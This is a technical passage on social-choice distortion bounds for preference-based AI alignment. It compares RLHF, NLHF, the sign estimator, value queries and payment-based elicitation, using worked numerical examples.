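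C measures how far the logistic curve is from a straight line. It is the curve's slope at the centre, β/4, divided by its average slope over utility differences from 0 to 1, which is σ(β) − ½. Less noise makes C larger, because people with weak preferences then choose almost as consistently as people with strong ones. When β is large, C is about β/2, and without noise the loss is unbounded. When β is close to 0, C is close to 1, but the developer then needs far more comparisons to detect any pattern.

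Gölz and colleagues suggest that one way to choose a realistic β is to assume people pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. This gives a β of about 4.6 and a C of 2.34.

### Training a model that no other model beats

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, achieves the smallest possible worst-case loss. It skips fitting a reward and looks for a model whose answers win at least half of the comparisons, on average, against any other model's answers. For a single prompt and a fixed list of answers, the solution is the maximal lottery. With a real language model, developers approximate it by training the model to beat answers from its own earlier versions (self-play).

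The proof that NLHF's loss factor is at most C is short. Let U(x) be the average utility of answer x. At β = 5, any two answers satisfy

(win rate of x against y) − ½ ≤ 1.25·U(x) − 0.493·U(y)

Here 1.25 is β/4 and 0.493 is σ(5) − ½. To see why this is true, consider one person:

- If the person prefers x, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at the centre. The person's chance of picking x therefore exceeds ½ by at most 1.25(u(x) − u(y)).
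- If the person prefers y, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its centre to its value at a difference of −1. The chance then exceeds ½ by at most 0.493(u(x) − u(y)), which is a negative number.

Both limits are no greater than 1.25u(x) − 0.493u(y), and averaging over everyone gives the inequality.

Let x* be the answer with the highest average utility. The NLHF model wins at least half of its comparisons with x*, so the left-hand side is at least 0 when we substitute the model for x and x* for y. This gives 0.493·U(x*) ≤ 1.25·U(NLHF), so U(x*) is at most 2.53 times U(NLHF).

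With limited data, NLHF can fall short of this guarantee. The shortfall is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, but it also depends on how often people compare the least-compared pair of answers. Most pairs of possible answers to a prompt never appear in the data, so in practice a developer has to predict the missing comparisons, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in those predictions.

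### How much more RLHF can lose

With no limit on how far the model moves, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. In the following population, with β = 5, that can be a poor choice:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 16% of people | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 64% of people | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average utility | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.088 |

Answer a wins 50.3% of its comparisons with b and 58% of those with c. With one wording of each answer, a has the highest Borda score. But if the data contain 50 wordings of b, an answer's score depends almost entirely on how it does against b. Answer c does slightly better there than a, winning 50.9% of the time. Overall, c wins 50.7% of its comparisons and a wins 50.4%. RLHF therefore picks c, which lowers average utility by a factor of 3.2 compared with a. NLHF picks a, which has the highest average utility.

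Gölz and colleagues use populations of this kind to prove that the worst-case loss of RLHF is always greater than C, and at least about β when β is large. They also prove that it is at most C². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* improves this to 2C, which is the smaller of the two once β exceeds about 3.8. The new proof compares every answer with an imaginary one that is worth nothing to anybody. Let w be the Borda winner, and let Ū be the average utility of a randomly drawn competitor. At β = 5, the steps are:

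1. The winner's score is at least ½, because the highest score can't be below the average. The inequality from the NLHF proof then gives 0.493·Ū ≤ 1.25·U(w).
2. Because the curve is never steeper than 1.25, the score of w is at most 1.25·U(w) higher than the imaginary answer's.
3. The score of x* is at least 0.493·(U(x*) − Ū) higher than the imaginary answer's. Since x* doesn't score higher than w, this amount is also at most 1.25·U(w).
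4. Adding the inequalities from steps 1 and 3 gives 0.493·U(x*) ≤ 2.5·U(w). The loss factor is therefore at most 5.07.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst-case loss factor, NLHF | Worst-case loss factor, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 10.00 |

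The last column gives a range because the exact worst case for RLHF is unknown. If people's choices are very noisy, the two methods have almost the same guarantee, so a developer has little reason on these grounds to switch.

### When the model must stay close to the reference model

Real training limits how far the model can move, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence. The fair comparison is then with the best model within the limit, and RLHF can do much worse by that standard. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with β = 5, people have these utilities:

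| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 97.5% of people | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

The reference model gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c. The limit lets training move all the probability to a, or all of it to b, but prevents it from making c likely. The best model within the limit therefore always gives a.

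Suppose, though, that the data contain a thousand wordings of c, so nearly every comparison involves c. Both a and b usually lose to it, but b wins 3.1% of the time and a only 3.0%, because b's few supporters almost always pick b. RLHF therefore gives b a higher reward than a, although people who compare the two directly pick a 71% of the time. The trained model outputs b, and average utility is 0.025 instead of 0.195, a loss factor of 7.8. Without the limit, RLHF would have picked c, the best answer.

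The loss in this example grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, the loss factor is about 500 for a similar population in which 0.02% of people want b.

NLHF avoids the problem because it compares the model only with other models within the limit. In the example, a beats b, so NLHF picks a. Its guarantee of C still holds, since the proof requires only that the trained model doesn't lose to the best permitted one. The same proof works for other limits on how far the model can move, as long as any mixture of two permitted models is also permitted.

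If the developer uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee is weaker, because it compares the NLHF model only with models at least as close to the reference model. A method that always returned the reference model would meet this standard perfectly, since it would be compared only with the reference model.

The exponential loss requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. A developer can avoid this mismatch by drawing the answers for comparison from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much RLHF can lose in that case, except that the worst case is still at least about β. They also show that if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's loss can be unlimited at any β, while NLHF keeps its guarantee.

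NLHF has its own weakness with near-duplicates. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however similar they are to the original.

### Other voting rules with noisy voters

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* applies the same approach to elections in which people submit noisy rankings. Each voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^(βu), then a second choice from the remaining alternatives in the same way, and so on. The probability that a voter ranks one alternative above another is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model.

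| Rule | Worst-case loss factor |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | C |
| Borda count and Copeland's rule | at most 2C, and at least about β when β is large |
| Plurality Veto | at least (β ln m)/6 for a wide range of β and m |
| Plurality | at least about half of m or half of e^β, whichever is smaller |
| Random dictatorship | at least about m when β is large, and at most m·e^β |

Without noise, plurality has nearly the best guarantee of any deterministic rule on the unit-sum scale, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule have none. With noise, both have better guarantees than plurality. Few social choice theorists recommend plurality, and Gölz and colleagues consider its high ranking a drawback of judging rules by distortion without noise.

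Plurality does badly because similar alternatives split the vote. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and β is 5. A small group, 1.7% of voters, values one alternative, W, at 1 and the other 99 at 0. The remaining voters value W at 0 and each of the others at 1. W gets 1.03% of first-place votes, and each of the others gets 1.00%. W therefore wins, although any other alternative would have given 58 times as much average utility.

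Plurality Veto has the best possible guarantee for a deterministic rule when preferences reflect distances, but here its worst case grows with the number of alternatives. At β = 10, the formula in the table gives 10 for 400 alternatives and 23 for a million.

The proof for the Borda count also works for Copeland's rule, with one change. A Copeland winner w either beats x* or beats some alternative y that beats x*. In the second case, y takes the place of the randomly drawn competitor, and the same inequalities give 2C.

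Lotteries still do better than deterministic rules, but by much less than in elections without noise. For large β, any deterministic rule that uses only majority margins, rounded to a fixed precision, can lose a factor of nearly (5/8)β, while the maximal lottery never loses much more than β/2. The best possible guarantee for deterministic rules in general is unknown.

### Counting wrong predictions instead

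A developer can do better than C if they are willing to assume more about the population. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's differences from the average are symmetric. This means that, for any two answers, people who favour one of them by more than the average person does are balanced by people who favour it by less, to the same extent. The answer with the higher average utility then wins more than half of the comparisons, because two answers with the same average utility would each win half, and raising the average utility of one raises its win rate.

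Standard RLHF can still get the order wrong. Suppose β is 5. Answer a is worth 1 to half the people and 0.10 to the other half, b is worth 0.50 to everyone, and c is worth 0.20 to everyone. Answer a has the highest average utility, 0.55, and beats b 52% of the time. But a beats c only 68% of the time, while b beats c 82% of the time, so b has the higher Borda score and gets the higher reward.

The *sign estimator* of Aouad and colleagues changes only the loss function, replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with the number of comparisons in which the losing answer has the higher reward. Minimising this number exactly is NP-hard in general, so in practice they use a smooth approximation and gradually sharpen it during training. Developers can use essentially the same loss to imitate the Kemeny rule. In the example, the majority prefers the answer with higher average utility in every pair, so the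 estimator ranks the answers a, b, c.

They also explain why RLHF goes wrong when each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution, RLHF learns a weighted average of people's feature weights that counts people more when their choices are less certain. If someone is equally likely to pick either answer in a comparison, their influence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they would pick one answer 99% of the time, it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Each person's weight is the average of these numbers over all comparisons, so people with stronger preferences tend to have less influence.

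For these linear utilities, the sign estimator finds the correct average direction of people's preferences given enough data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. Earlier general methods needed exponentially more comparisons as the number of features grew. The guarantee also requires the data to include pairs of very similar answers, with differences across the pairs covering every possible direction.

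Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 "digital twins", simulated people each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, the language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer the first answer. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each twin's utilities, generated comparisons from those utilities, and checked how well each method recovered the average utility. They did not force the twins' preferences to be symmetric.

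With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and the correct direction was 63° for RLHF and 41° for the sign estimator. RLHF ranked 12–13% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. A more complicated method, which sorted people into two groups and fitted a reward to each, did better than RLHF but worse than the sign estimator. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between the twins.

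This is encouraging evidence for such a simple change, but the preferences came from a language model's guesses about people. The results also count wrongly ordered pairs without measuring how much utility each mistake loses. A method can order many pairs wrongly and lose little utility if the answers in each pair are almost equally good.

The symmetry assumption fails when a minority feels strongly. In another of Aouad and colleagues' examples, 70% of people slightly prefer x to y and pick it 73% of the time. The other 30% prefer y so strongly that they almost never pick x. x wins about 0.7 × 0.73 = 51% of the comparisons, however much utility the minority loses. They use the example to criticise RLHF, but with only two answers the sign estimator also picks x, because it follows the majority.

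### Model leaderboards

Public leaderboards combine comparisons in a similar way. On Chatbot Arena, as Gölz and colleagues describe it, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. The site fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all these choices and ranks the language models by their fitted rewards. If a model's "usability" is its average utility over random users and tasks, the results for RLHF without a limit apply directly. At β = 5, the top-ranked model's usability could be less than a third of another listed model's, but no less than about a fifth.

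The example with 50 wordings of b shows how this could happen if a, b and c are language models and the groups are kinds of task. If one company enters 50 nearly identical versions of b, c rises to first place, although a beats every other model and has more than three times c's usability.

The limit of a fifth also assumes that the site draws the two models in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the gap in usability could be unlimited with some ways of choosing pairs. They ask whether Copeland's rule or maximal lotteries would give more reliable results. Both would put a first in this example. But a maximal lottery produces probabilities, and most visitors to a leaderboard want a full ranking.

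### How much the worst case says about real people

The population used to prove the lower bound is balanced so that every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. Real data usually contain clear winners, and a method with a worst-case factor of 5 may lose very little on them. In Boutilier and colleagues' test on joke ratings, the Borda count lost less than 1% on average. This shows that a rule with a very poor worst case can do well on real preferences, but it isn't a direct estimate of what RLHF loses, because the rankings were noiseless and the rating scale made every rule look better.

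The ratios also depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which we can't learn from comparisons. Suppose everyone values x at 0.03 and y at 0.01. Then x is three times as good, but at β = 5 it wins only 52.5% of the comparisons. If the utilities are 0.53 and 0.51, people choose the same way, but x is only 4% better. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* calls this a limitation of the whole approach, because people choose according to differences in utility, while distortion measures ratios. In the population whose best answer is hidden, a loss factor of about 2.5 corresponds to a difference in utility of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

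A more serious problem is that these guarantees assume β is the same for everyone. Noise reveals how much people care only if people who care equally are equally consistent. In the five-voter example, B won 66% of the comparisons because the A supporters often picked B. If the A supporters were more careful and always picked A, then A would win 61% of the comparisons, and both RLHF and NLHF would choose it. The loss factor would then be 2.04, the same as under plurality. Differences in annotators' carefulness, expertise or pay could therefore easily hide the information that these theorems rely on.

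High average utility can also leave some groups with very little. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF's guarantee covers the population as a whole, not each group within it. If 60% of people value only x and 40% value only y, NLHF always gives x, which is best on average but worth nothing to the 40%. When groups don't overlap, a developer can solve a separate NLHF problem for each. Brodkey and Tamez ask whether overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60, can all get the guarantee at once without the required data and computation growing quickly with the number of groups.

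## How much is gained by asking people for more than a ranking or one comparison?

Rankings and single comparisons do not measure how strongly people feel, but the group or the developer could ask them directly. One extra question can greatly improve a rule's worst-case guarantees, provided people answer honestly and use numbers in roughly the same way.

### Range ballots

The most direct way to get more than a ranking is range voting, which adds up the marks that voters give each alternative. If the marks equal people's utilities, range voting maximises total utility exactly. Boutilier and colleagues also mention coarser versions that allow only marks of −1, 0 and 1, or only 0 and 1, which is approval voting.

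People use marks differently. Someone whose marks all lie between 5 and 7 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses everything from 0 to 10, even if they care equally. Unit-range scaling fixes this by stretching each person's marks to cover the same range, but it also ignores real differences in how much the outcome matters to each person.

Another problem with coarse marks is that voters must decide where to draw the line, and their choice can change the winner. In the five-voter example, B wins by 5 to 3 if voters approve everything worth at least 0.30 to them, but A wins by 3 to 2 if they approve only their favourites.

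### Votes that measure utility by chance

In Caragiannis and Procaccia's scheme from the previous section, each voter votes for an alternative with probability equal to their utility for it. An A supporter in the five-voter example votes for A 40% of the time, for B 35% and for C 25%. The expected numbers of votes equal the alternatives' total utilities: 1.40 for A, 2.85 for B and 0.75 for C.

With five voters, luck matters a lot, and B wins about 74% of the time if a coin decides ties. With 50 voters in the same proportions, B wins more than 99% of the time. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result, which is roughly that distortion approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Ordinary plurality collects the same amount of information from each voter but elects A however many voters there are.

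Caragiannis and Procaccia designed the scheme for software agents. A person would have to know their utilities and then vote according to a random draw, even if that meant voting against their favourite. The supporters of A would do better by ignoring the draw and always voting for A.

The rule can randomise instead. It draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each voter and asks the voter to approve every option worth more than that. An A supporter then approves B 35% of the time, so expected approvals again equal total utility. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2018 rule by Bhaskar and colleagues, which uses random thresholds, also approaches a distortion of 1 in large electorates.

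### Asking for one or two utilities

Amanatidis and colleagues study rules that combine full rankings with each voter's answers to a few *value queries*, such as "How much is B worth to you?" In their simplest rule, every voter gives a value for each of their top λ alternatives. All other values count as zero, and the alternative with the highest total wins.

With λ = 1, each of the three A supporters in the five-voter example answers 0.40, and each of the two B supporters answers 0.90. B wins by 1.80 to 1.20, so one question is enough to find the best alternative.

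The rule's distortion is at most 1 + (m−1)/λ. To prove this for λ = 1, let y be the winner and x the best alternative. Voters who rank x first contribute at most y's total to x's welfare, since y has the highest total. Every other voter values x no more than their own favourite. These voters form at most m−1 groups by favourite, and the answers in each group also add up to at most y's total. So x has at most m times the welfare of y.

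This proof does not assume that each voter's utilities are scaled to a unit sum or unit range. Without such scaling, every deterministic rule that uses only rankings has unbounded distortion. But the numbers that voters report must already be comparable across voters.

No rule that asks only one value query per voter can improve on order m. Ebadian and Shah, in *Every Bit Helps*, found the best possible growth rate for any fixed number of queries. With λ queries per voter and at least as many voters as alternatives, it is of order m^(1/λ). For 100 alternatives and two queries, their rule works as follows:

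1. Each voter submits a ranking and states how much their favourite is worth. This number becomes the voter's weight.
2. The rule looks for a shortlist of ten alternatives that represents the voters well. For any alternative left out, the voters who prefer it to the whole shortlist should hold less than a tenth of the total weight.
3. Each voter states how much their favourite on the shortlist is worth.
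4. A voter who values y at 0.2 must value everything ranked above y at 0.2 or more. The rule therefore credits each alternative with the highest lower limit that each voter's answers imply, and elects the one with the most credit.

Let F be the sum of the first answers and S the sum of the second answers. Each first answer is about one of 100 alternatives, so at least one alternative has a credit of F/100 or more. Each second answer is about one of ten alternatives, so at least one of them has a credit of S/10 or more. The winner's welfare is therefore at least F/100 and at least S/10.

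The welfare of the best alternative, x, comes from two groups of voters. Those who prefer x to the whole shortlist value it no more than their overall favourite, so they contribute less than F/10, which is at most ten times the winner's welfare. The remaining voters value x no more than their favourite on the shortlist, so they contribute at most S, which is also at most ten times the winner's welfare. The distortion is therefore at most 20, compared with 100 for one query.

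Step 2 can't always be done perfectly, because a perfectly representative shortlist may not exist, as the example with two trios of candidates showed. Ebadian and Shah rely on a theorem that allows the voters who prefer an outside alternative to hold just over 32 times as much weight as they could with a perfect shortlist. For 100 alternatives, the same argument then gives a guarantee of only about 330, which is worse than the 100 that the first query already guarantees. With a million alternatives, the second query lowers the worst-case guarantee from 1,000,000 to about 33,000. A group can do much better if its own rankings allow a more representative shortlist.

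Even with perfect shortlists, further queries soon stop improving Ebadian and Shah's bound. With λ queries and m alternatives, the bound is λ·m^(1/λ). For 100 alternatives, this is 100 with one query, 20 with two, 14 with three and 13 with four.

Another method from Amanatidis and colleagues keeps the distortion below a constant for any number of alternatives. It uses binary search to find how far down each voter's ranking the alternatives are still worth at least half as much as the favourite, then a quarter as much, an eighth and so on. This takes on the order of log²m queries per voter for m alternatives. With 100 alternatives, log²m is about 44, so it might be almost as easy for the voter to state a value for every alternative.

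If each voter's utilities add up to 1, voters don't have to give numbers. Questions such as "Is x at least twice as good as y?" achieve constant distortion, just as numerical questions do. Both methods need on the order of log²m questions per voter, where m is the number of options.

Results for the average case are more encouraging. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that when each utility is either 0 or 1, asking each voter for their utility for just one option achieves approximately the best possible average distortion. They had found that rankings alone can lose most of the welfare even on average when utilities are random.

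### Short messages that beat full rankings

We can measure the length of a voter's answer in *bits*, where the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. With 100 alternatives, a full ranking takes 525 bits, while naming a favourite takes 6.6. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues asked how low the distortion can be for a given number of bits if the designer can choose both the question and the voting rule.

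In this method, voters give a rough value instead of an exact one. Suppose each voter names a favourite and says whether it is worth more than 0.1. The rule counts a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0.1, and picks the alternative with the highest total. With 100 alternatives on the unit-sum scale, a favourite is worth at least 0.01, so each vote's count overstates the favourite's value at most tenfold. The best alternative's welfare is at most 100 times the winner's total count, as in the proof for one value query. The distortion is therefore at most 1,000, compared with 10,000 for plurality.

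| Report from each voter, for 100 alternatives | Bits | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 6.6 | at most 10,000 |
| Favourite, and whether it is worth more than 0.1 | 7.6 | at most 1,000 |
| Favourite, and which of seven ranges its value is in | 9.5 | at most 193 |
| Full ranking, deterministic rule | 525 | at least 2,450 |
| Full ranking, lottery | 525 | at least 5 |
| Which of eight ranges every alternative's value is in | 300 | at most 3.8 |

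The method in the second row beats every deterministic rule that uses full rankings, with less than 2% of the bits. The method in the last row also beats the best randomised rule that uses rankings. Most of the bits in a ranking record the order of alternatives that may be almost worthless, while rough values show which alternatives matter.

The extra bit also works in the five-voter example. For three alternatives, the method sets the threshold at 0.58. All three A supporters answer "no" and both B supporters answer "yes", so B wins by 2 to 1.73.

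A deterministic rule needs at least as many bits from each voter as a plurality vote uses. Consider m voters, each of whom cares about a different one of the m alternatives and no other. If there are fewer than m possible answers, two of these voters must give the same answer. If the whole electorate gives that answer, everyone may care only about the same one of those two voters' alternatives, but the answers don't show which.

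Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, determined the trade-off between communication and distortion up to logarithmic factors. With m alternatives, a rule that guarantees a distortion of d needs about m/d bits per voter if the question is fixed in advance, and about m/d³ if the rule draws the question at random. If the group chooses k alternatives and each voter uses only their favourite among them, both numbers are divided by k.

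Their random question asks voters for a compressed summary of their utilities. The summaries are linear, so adding them up gives the summary of the alternatives' total utilities. The rule uses this sum to draw an alternative with probability nearly proportional to the square of its welfare, and to estimate that welfare to within a factor of 2. It does this about 4m/d³ times and elects the alternative with the highest estimate. Squaring makes an alternative that is far ahead of the rest likely to be drawn, and when there is no such alternative, the ones drawn are good enough.

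The logarithmic factors are large. With a million alternatives and d = 10, m/d is 100,000 and m/d³ is only 1,000, but the bound for the random question includes an extra factor of log³m, which is almost 8,000. Ignoring constants, the random question is therefore longer than the fixed one. At d = 100 the random question is shorter, at about 8,000 bits against 110,000 for the fixed one. Whatever its length, only a computer could answer such a question, while anyone can say whether their favourite is worth more than a tenth of the total.

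The trade-off assumes that every voter answers the same question. The random thresholds avoid these limits by giving voters different questions, and Caragiannis and Procaccia's scheme avoids them by having voters randomise separately. Mandal and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that real elections use a common ballot.

### Several comparisons from the same person

When annotators compare two AI answers and split evenly, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly want one answer and half the other. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. This matters most when the goal is to maximise something other than total utility, such as the Nash product, which is higher for an answer that everyone likes equally than for a divisive one with the same total.

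Asking the same person to repeat a comparison shows how consistent people are. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5. Indifferent people then give the same response both times in 50% of cases, and people whose utilities for the two answers differ by 1 do so in 98.7%. If choices contain no noise, repeating a comparison adds no information, so the second comparison has to be about a different pair. It then shows which preferences the same people tend to hold.

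Two comparisons per person are enough to reveal the whole mix of preferences in a population if utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and some mild further conditions hold. A developer could then maximise any measure of welfare. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues showed this for noisy choices, and Ge and colleagues for choices without noise.

In the population described in the previous section, 19.9% of people value answer *a* at 1 and the other answers at 0, while 80.1% value *a* at 0 and the others at 0.1. If each person compares *a* with another answer twice, they respond the same way 62% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs that don't include *a*. This shows that *a* is the answer people disagree about. But the results would be the same if everyone's utilities for *a* and the other answers were swapped, which would make *a* the worst answer instead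 of the best, so the theorems' conditions must exclude populations like this one. A third comparison would distinguish the two cases. People pick *a* all three times in 23.8% of cases and reject it all three times in 19.3%, and the swap would reverse these figures.

Developers can also ask people to pick the best of three answers. This distinguishes the two earlier cases that pairwise comparisons couldn't. If the rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b, nobody picks a, and if they are a, b, c and c, b, a, nobody picks b. Halpern and colleagues cite a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that best-of-three choices reveal essentially everything about the mix of preferences, again under conditions on its structure.

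### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should ask annotators directly how much better one answer is than another. Their problem differs slightly from social choice because they want to satisfy a single developer who cares about answers to many prompts. Training that improves some answers makes others worse. When they followed 100 test examples during a DPO run, the loss on 27 of them was higher than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

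Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons between answers can always find the best available model. Suppose one model is better on prompt 1 and another is better on prompt 2. A developer who cares mostly about prompt 1 wants the first model, and one who cares mostly about prompt 2 wants the second. Both developers give the same comparisons, so the method picks the same model for both and is wrong for one of them. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and the other improves the style of two answers. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth only 0.2.

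Standard RLHF tries to infer strength of preference from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum object that these frequencies can be nearly the same even when the stakes differ. For example, almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the developer can't observe the frequencies.

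They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Amounts of money can be compared meaningfully, since $5 is five times $1, whereas a rating of 5 isn't five times as good as a rating of 1. They then changed DPO to fit differences in reward to the stated payments instead of predicting which answer wins. With enough data, this finds the best model, assuming the developer's utility is proportional to money.

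Five annotators named hypothetical payments for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. They reported that each pair took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the method in three ways:

- **A choice between two small models.** Annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. Training on payments favoured the model they preferred overall in 90% of 401 trials, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, with indifference counting as a success for both.
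- **Simulated payments.** A reward model supplied exact differences in value instead of human answers. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on them reached an average reward 50% higher than with DPO.
- **Real payments.** The same language model, trained on the annotators' payments, gave the preferred answer about as often as with DPO, 51.6% of the time against 51.1%. When the researchers weighted each case by the payment, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on questions of style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that pits models against GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

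The first test is the most convincing because it checks the overall choice against what people said they wanted. The second shows how much perfect information about the strength of preferences would help, but it doesn't show how much of that information people can supply. The gains in the third are modest but fit the theory's prediction, with better results where more is at stake and worse results on style.

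Using payments to combine different people's preferences would need more justification because, as under VCG, a rich annotator may offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, which gives all annotators the same spread. Like unit-range scaling, this ignores any real difference in how much people have at stake.

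Halpern and colleagues mention another possible signal, the time annotators take to decide, which requires no extra effort from them. People may choose faster when their preference is stronger. But decision time also depends on how long the answers are and how fast the person reads, so a developer would at least have to compare each time with the same person's usual time on similar answers.

### Noise, effort and exaggeration

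Amanatidis and colleagues note that their guarantees still hold, with worse constants, if every answer to a value query is within a fixed factor of the truth. For example, if each answer under their one-query rule is between half and twice the true value, the rule may overrate the winner by a factor of 2 and underrate the best alternative by a factor of 2, so the guarantee becomes at most four times worse.

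Exaggeration is more dangerous because it isn't random. If two of the three A supporters in the five-voter example answer the single value query with 1 instead of 0.40, A wins by 2.40 to 1.80. Hired annotators who compare chatbot answers have less reason to exaggerate than voters with a stake in the result, so asking them for numbers seems safer.

Effort is harder to compare. Most of the theory on value queries assumes that ranking takes voters no effort and that giving numbers takes a lot, but ranking 100 alternatives is a lot of work. Ebadian and Shah suggest assigning an amount of effort to each kind of question and designing rules that stay within a fixed total. Their own rule asks a second question that depends on everyone's first answers, so voters have to come back for another round.

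### One model or several

Better information about people's preferences also makes it possible to stop looking for one answer that suits everybody. In the three-group population used earlier, 60% of people strongly favour answer a, 30% slightly favour b over c, and 10% slightly favour c over b. The possible policies give very different averages:

| Policy | Average utility |
|---|---|
| b for everyone, as in RLHF without a penalty | 2.8 |
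| A random draw for everyone: a 60%, b 30%, c 10% | 4.64 |
| a for everyone | 6 |
| a for the first group, b for the other two | 7 |
| Each person's favourite | 7.1 |

Total utility is never lower when each person gets their favourite answer than when everyone gets the same one. This also avoids comparing utilities between people, since nobody gains at another's expense. Here, two models are enough to get almost all of the benefit.

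Drawing at random from several models preserves the variety of views in the population, but it often gives people an answer that suits someone else, so total utility is lower than with the best single answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to build such systems. Most methods sort annotators into groups, by demographics or by their choices, and fit a reward function to each group. A more individual approach is to describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on shared reward functions, and estimate these numbers from a handful of their choices. The system can then pick the model that suits the user, or show several answers side by side and let the user choose.

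The two-model system helps only if it matches people to models fairly accurately. If it sends 20% of each group to the wrong model, average utility falls from 7 to 5.96, slightly less than if everyone got *a*. The first group loses most, because its members have the most at stake. When a user's group is uncertain, the system should give more weight to the mistake that would lose more utility, which again requires information about strength of preference.

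Personalising makes most sense when an answer affects only the person who asked. A town can't build a separate library for each resident, and a model's answer to someone who wants to harm others affects more people than the user. In such cases, somebody still has to weigh one person's utility against another's. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a model fitted to each user may narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite proposals to limit personalisation. A utilitarian has reason to take that warning seriously if the answers people choose are not the ones that make their lives go best.
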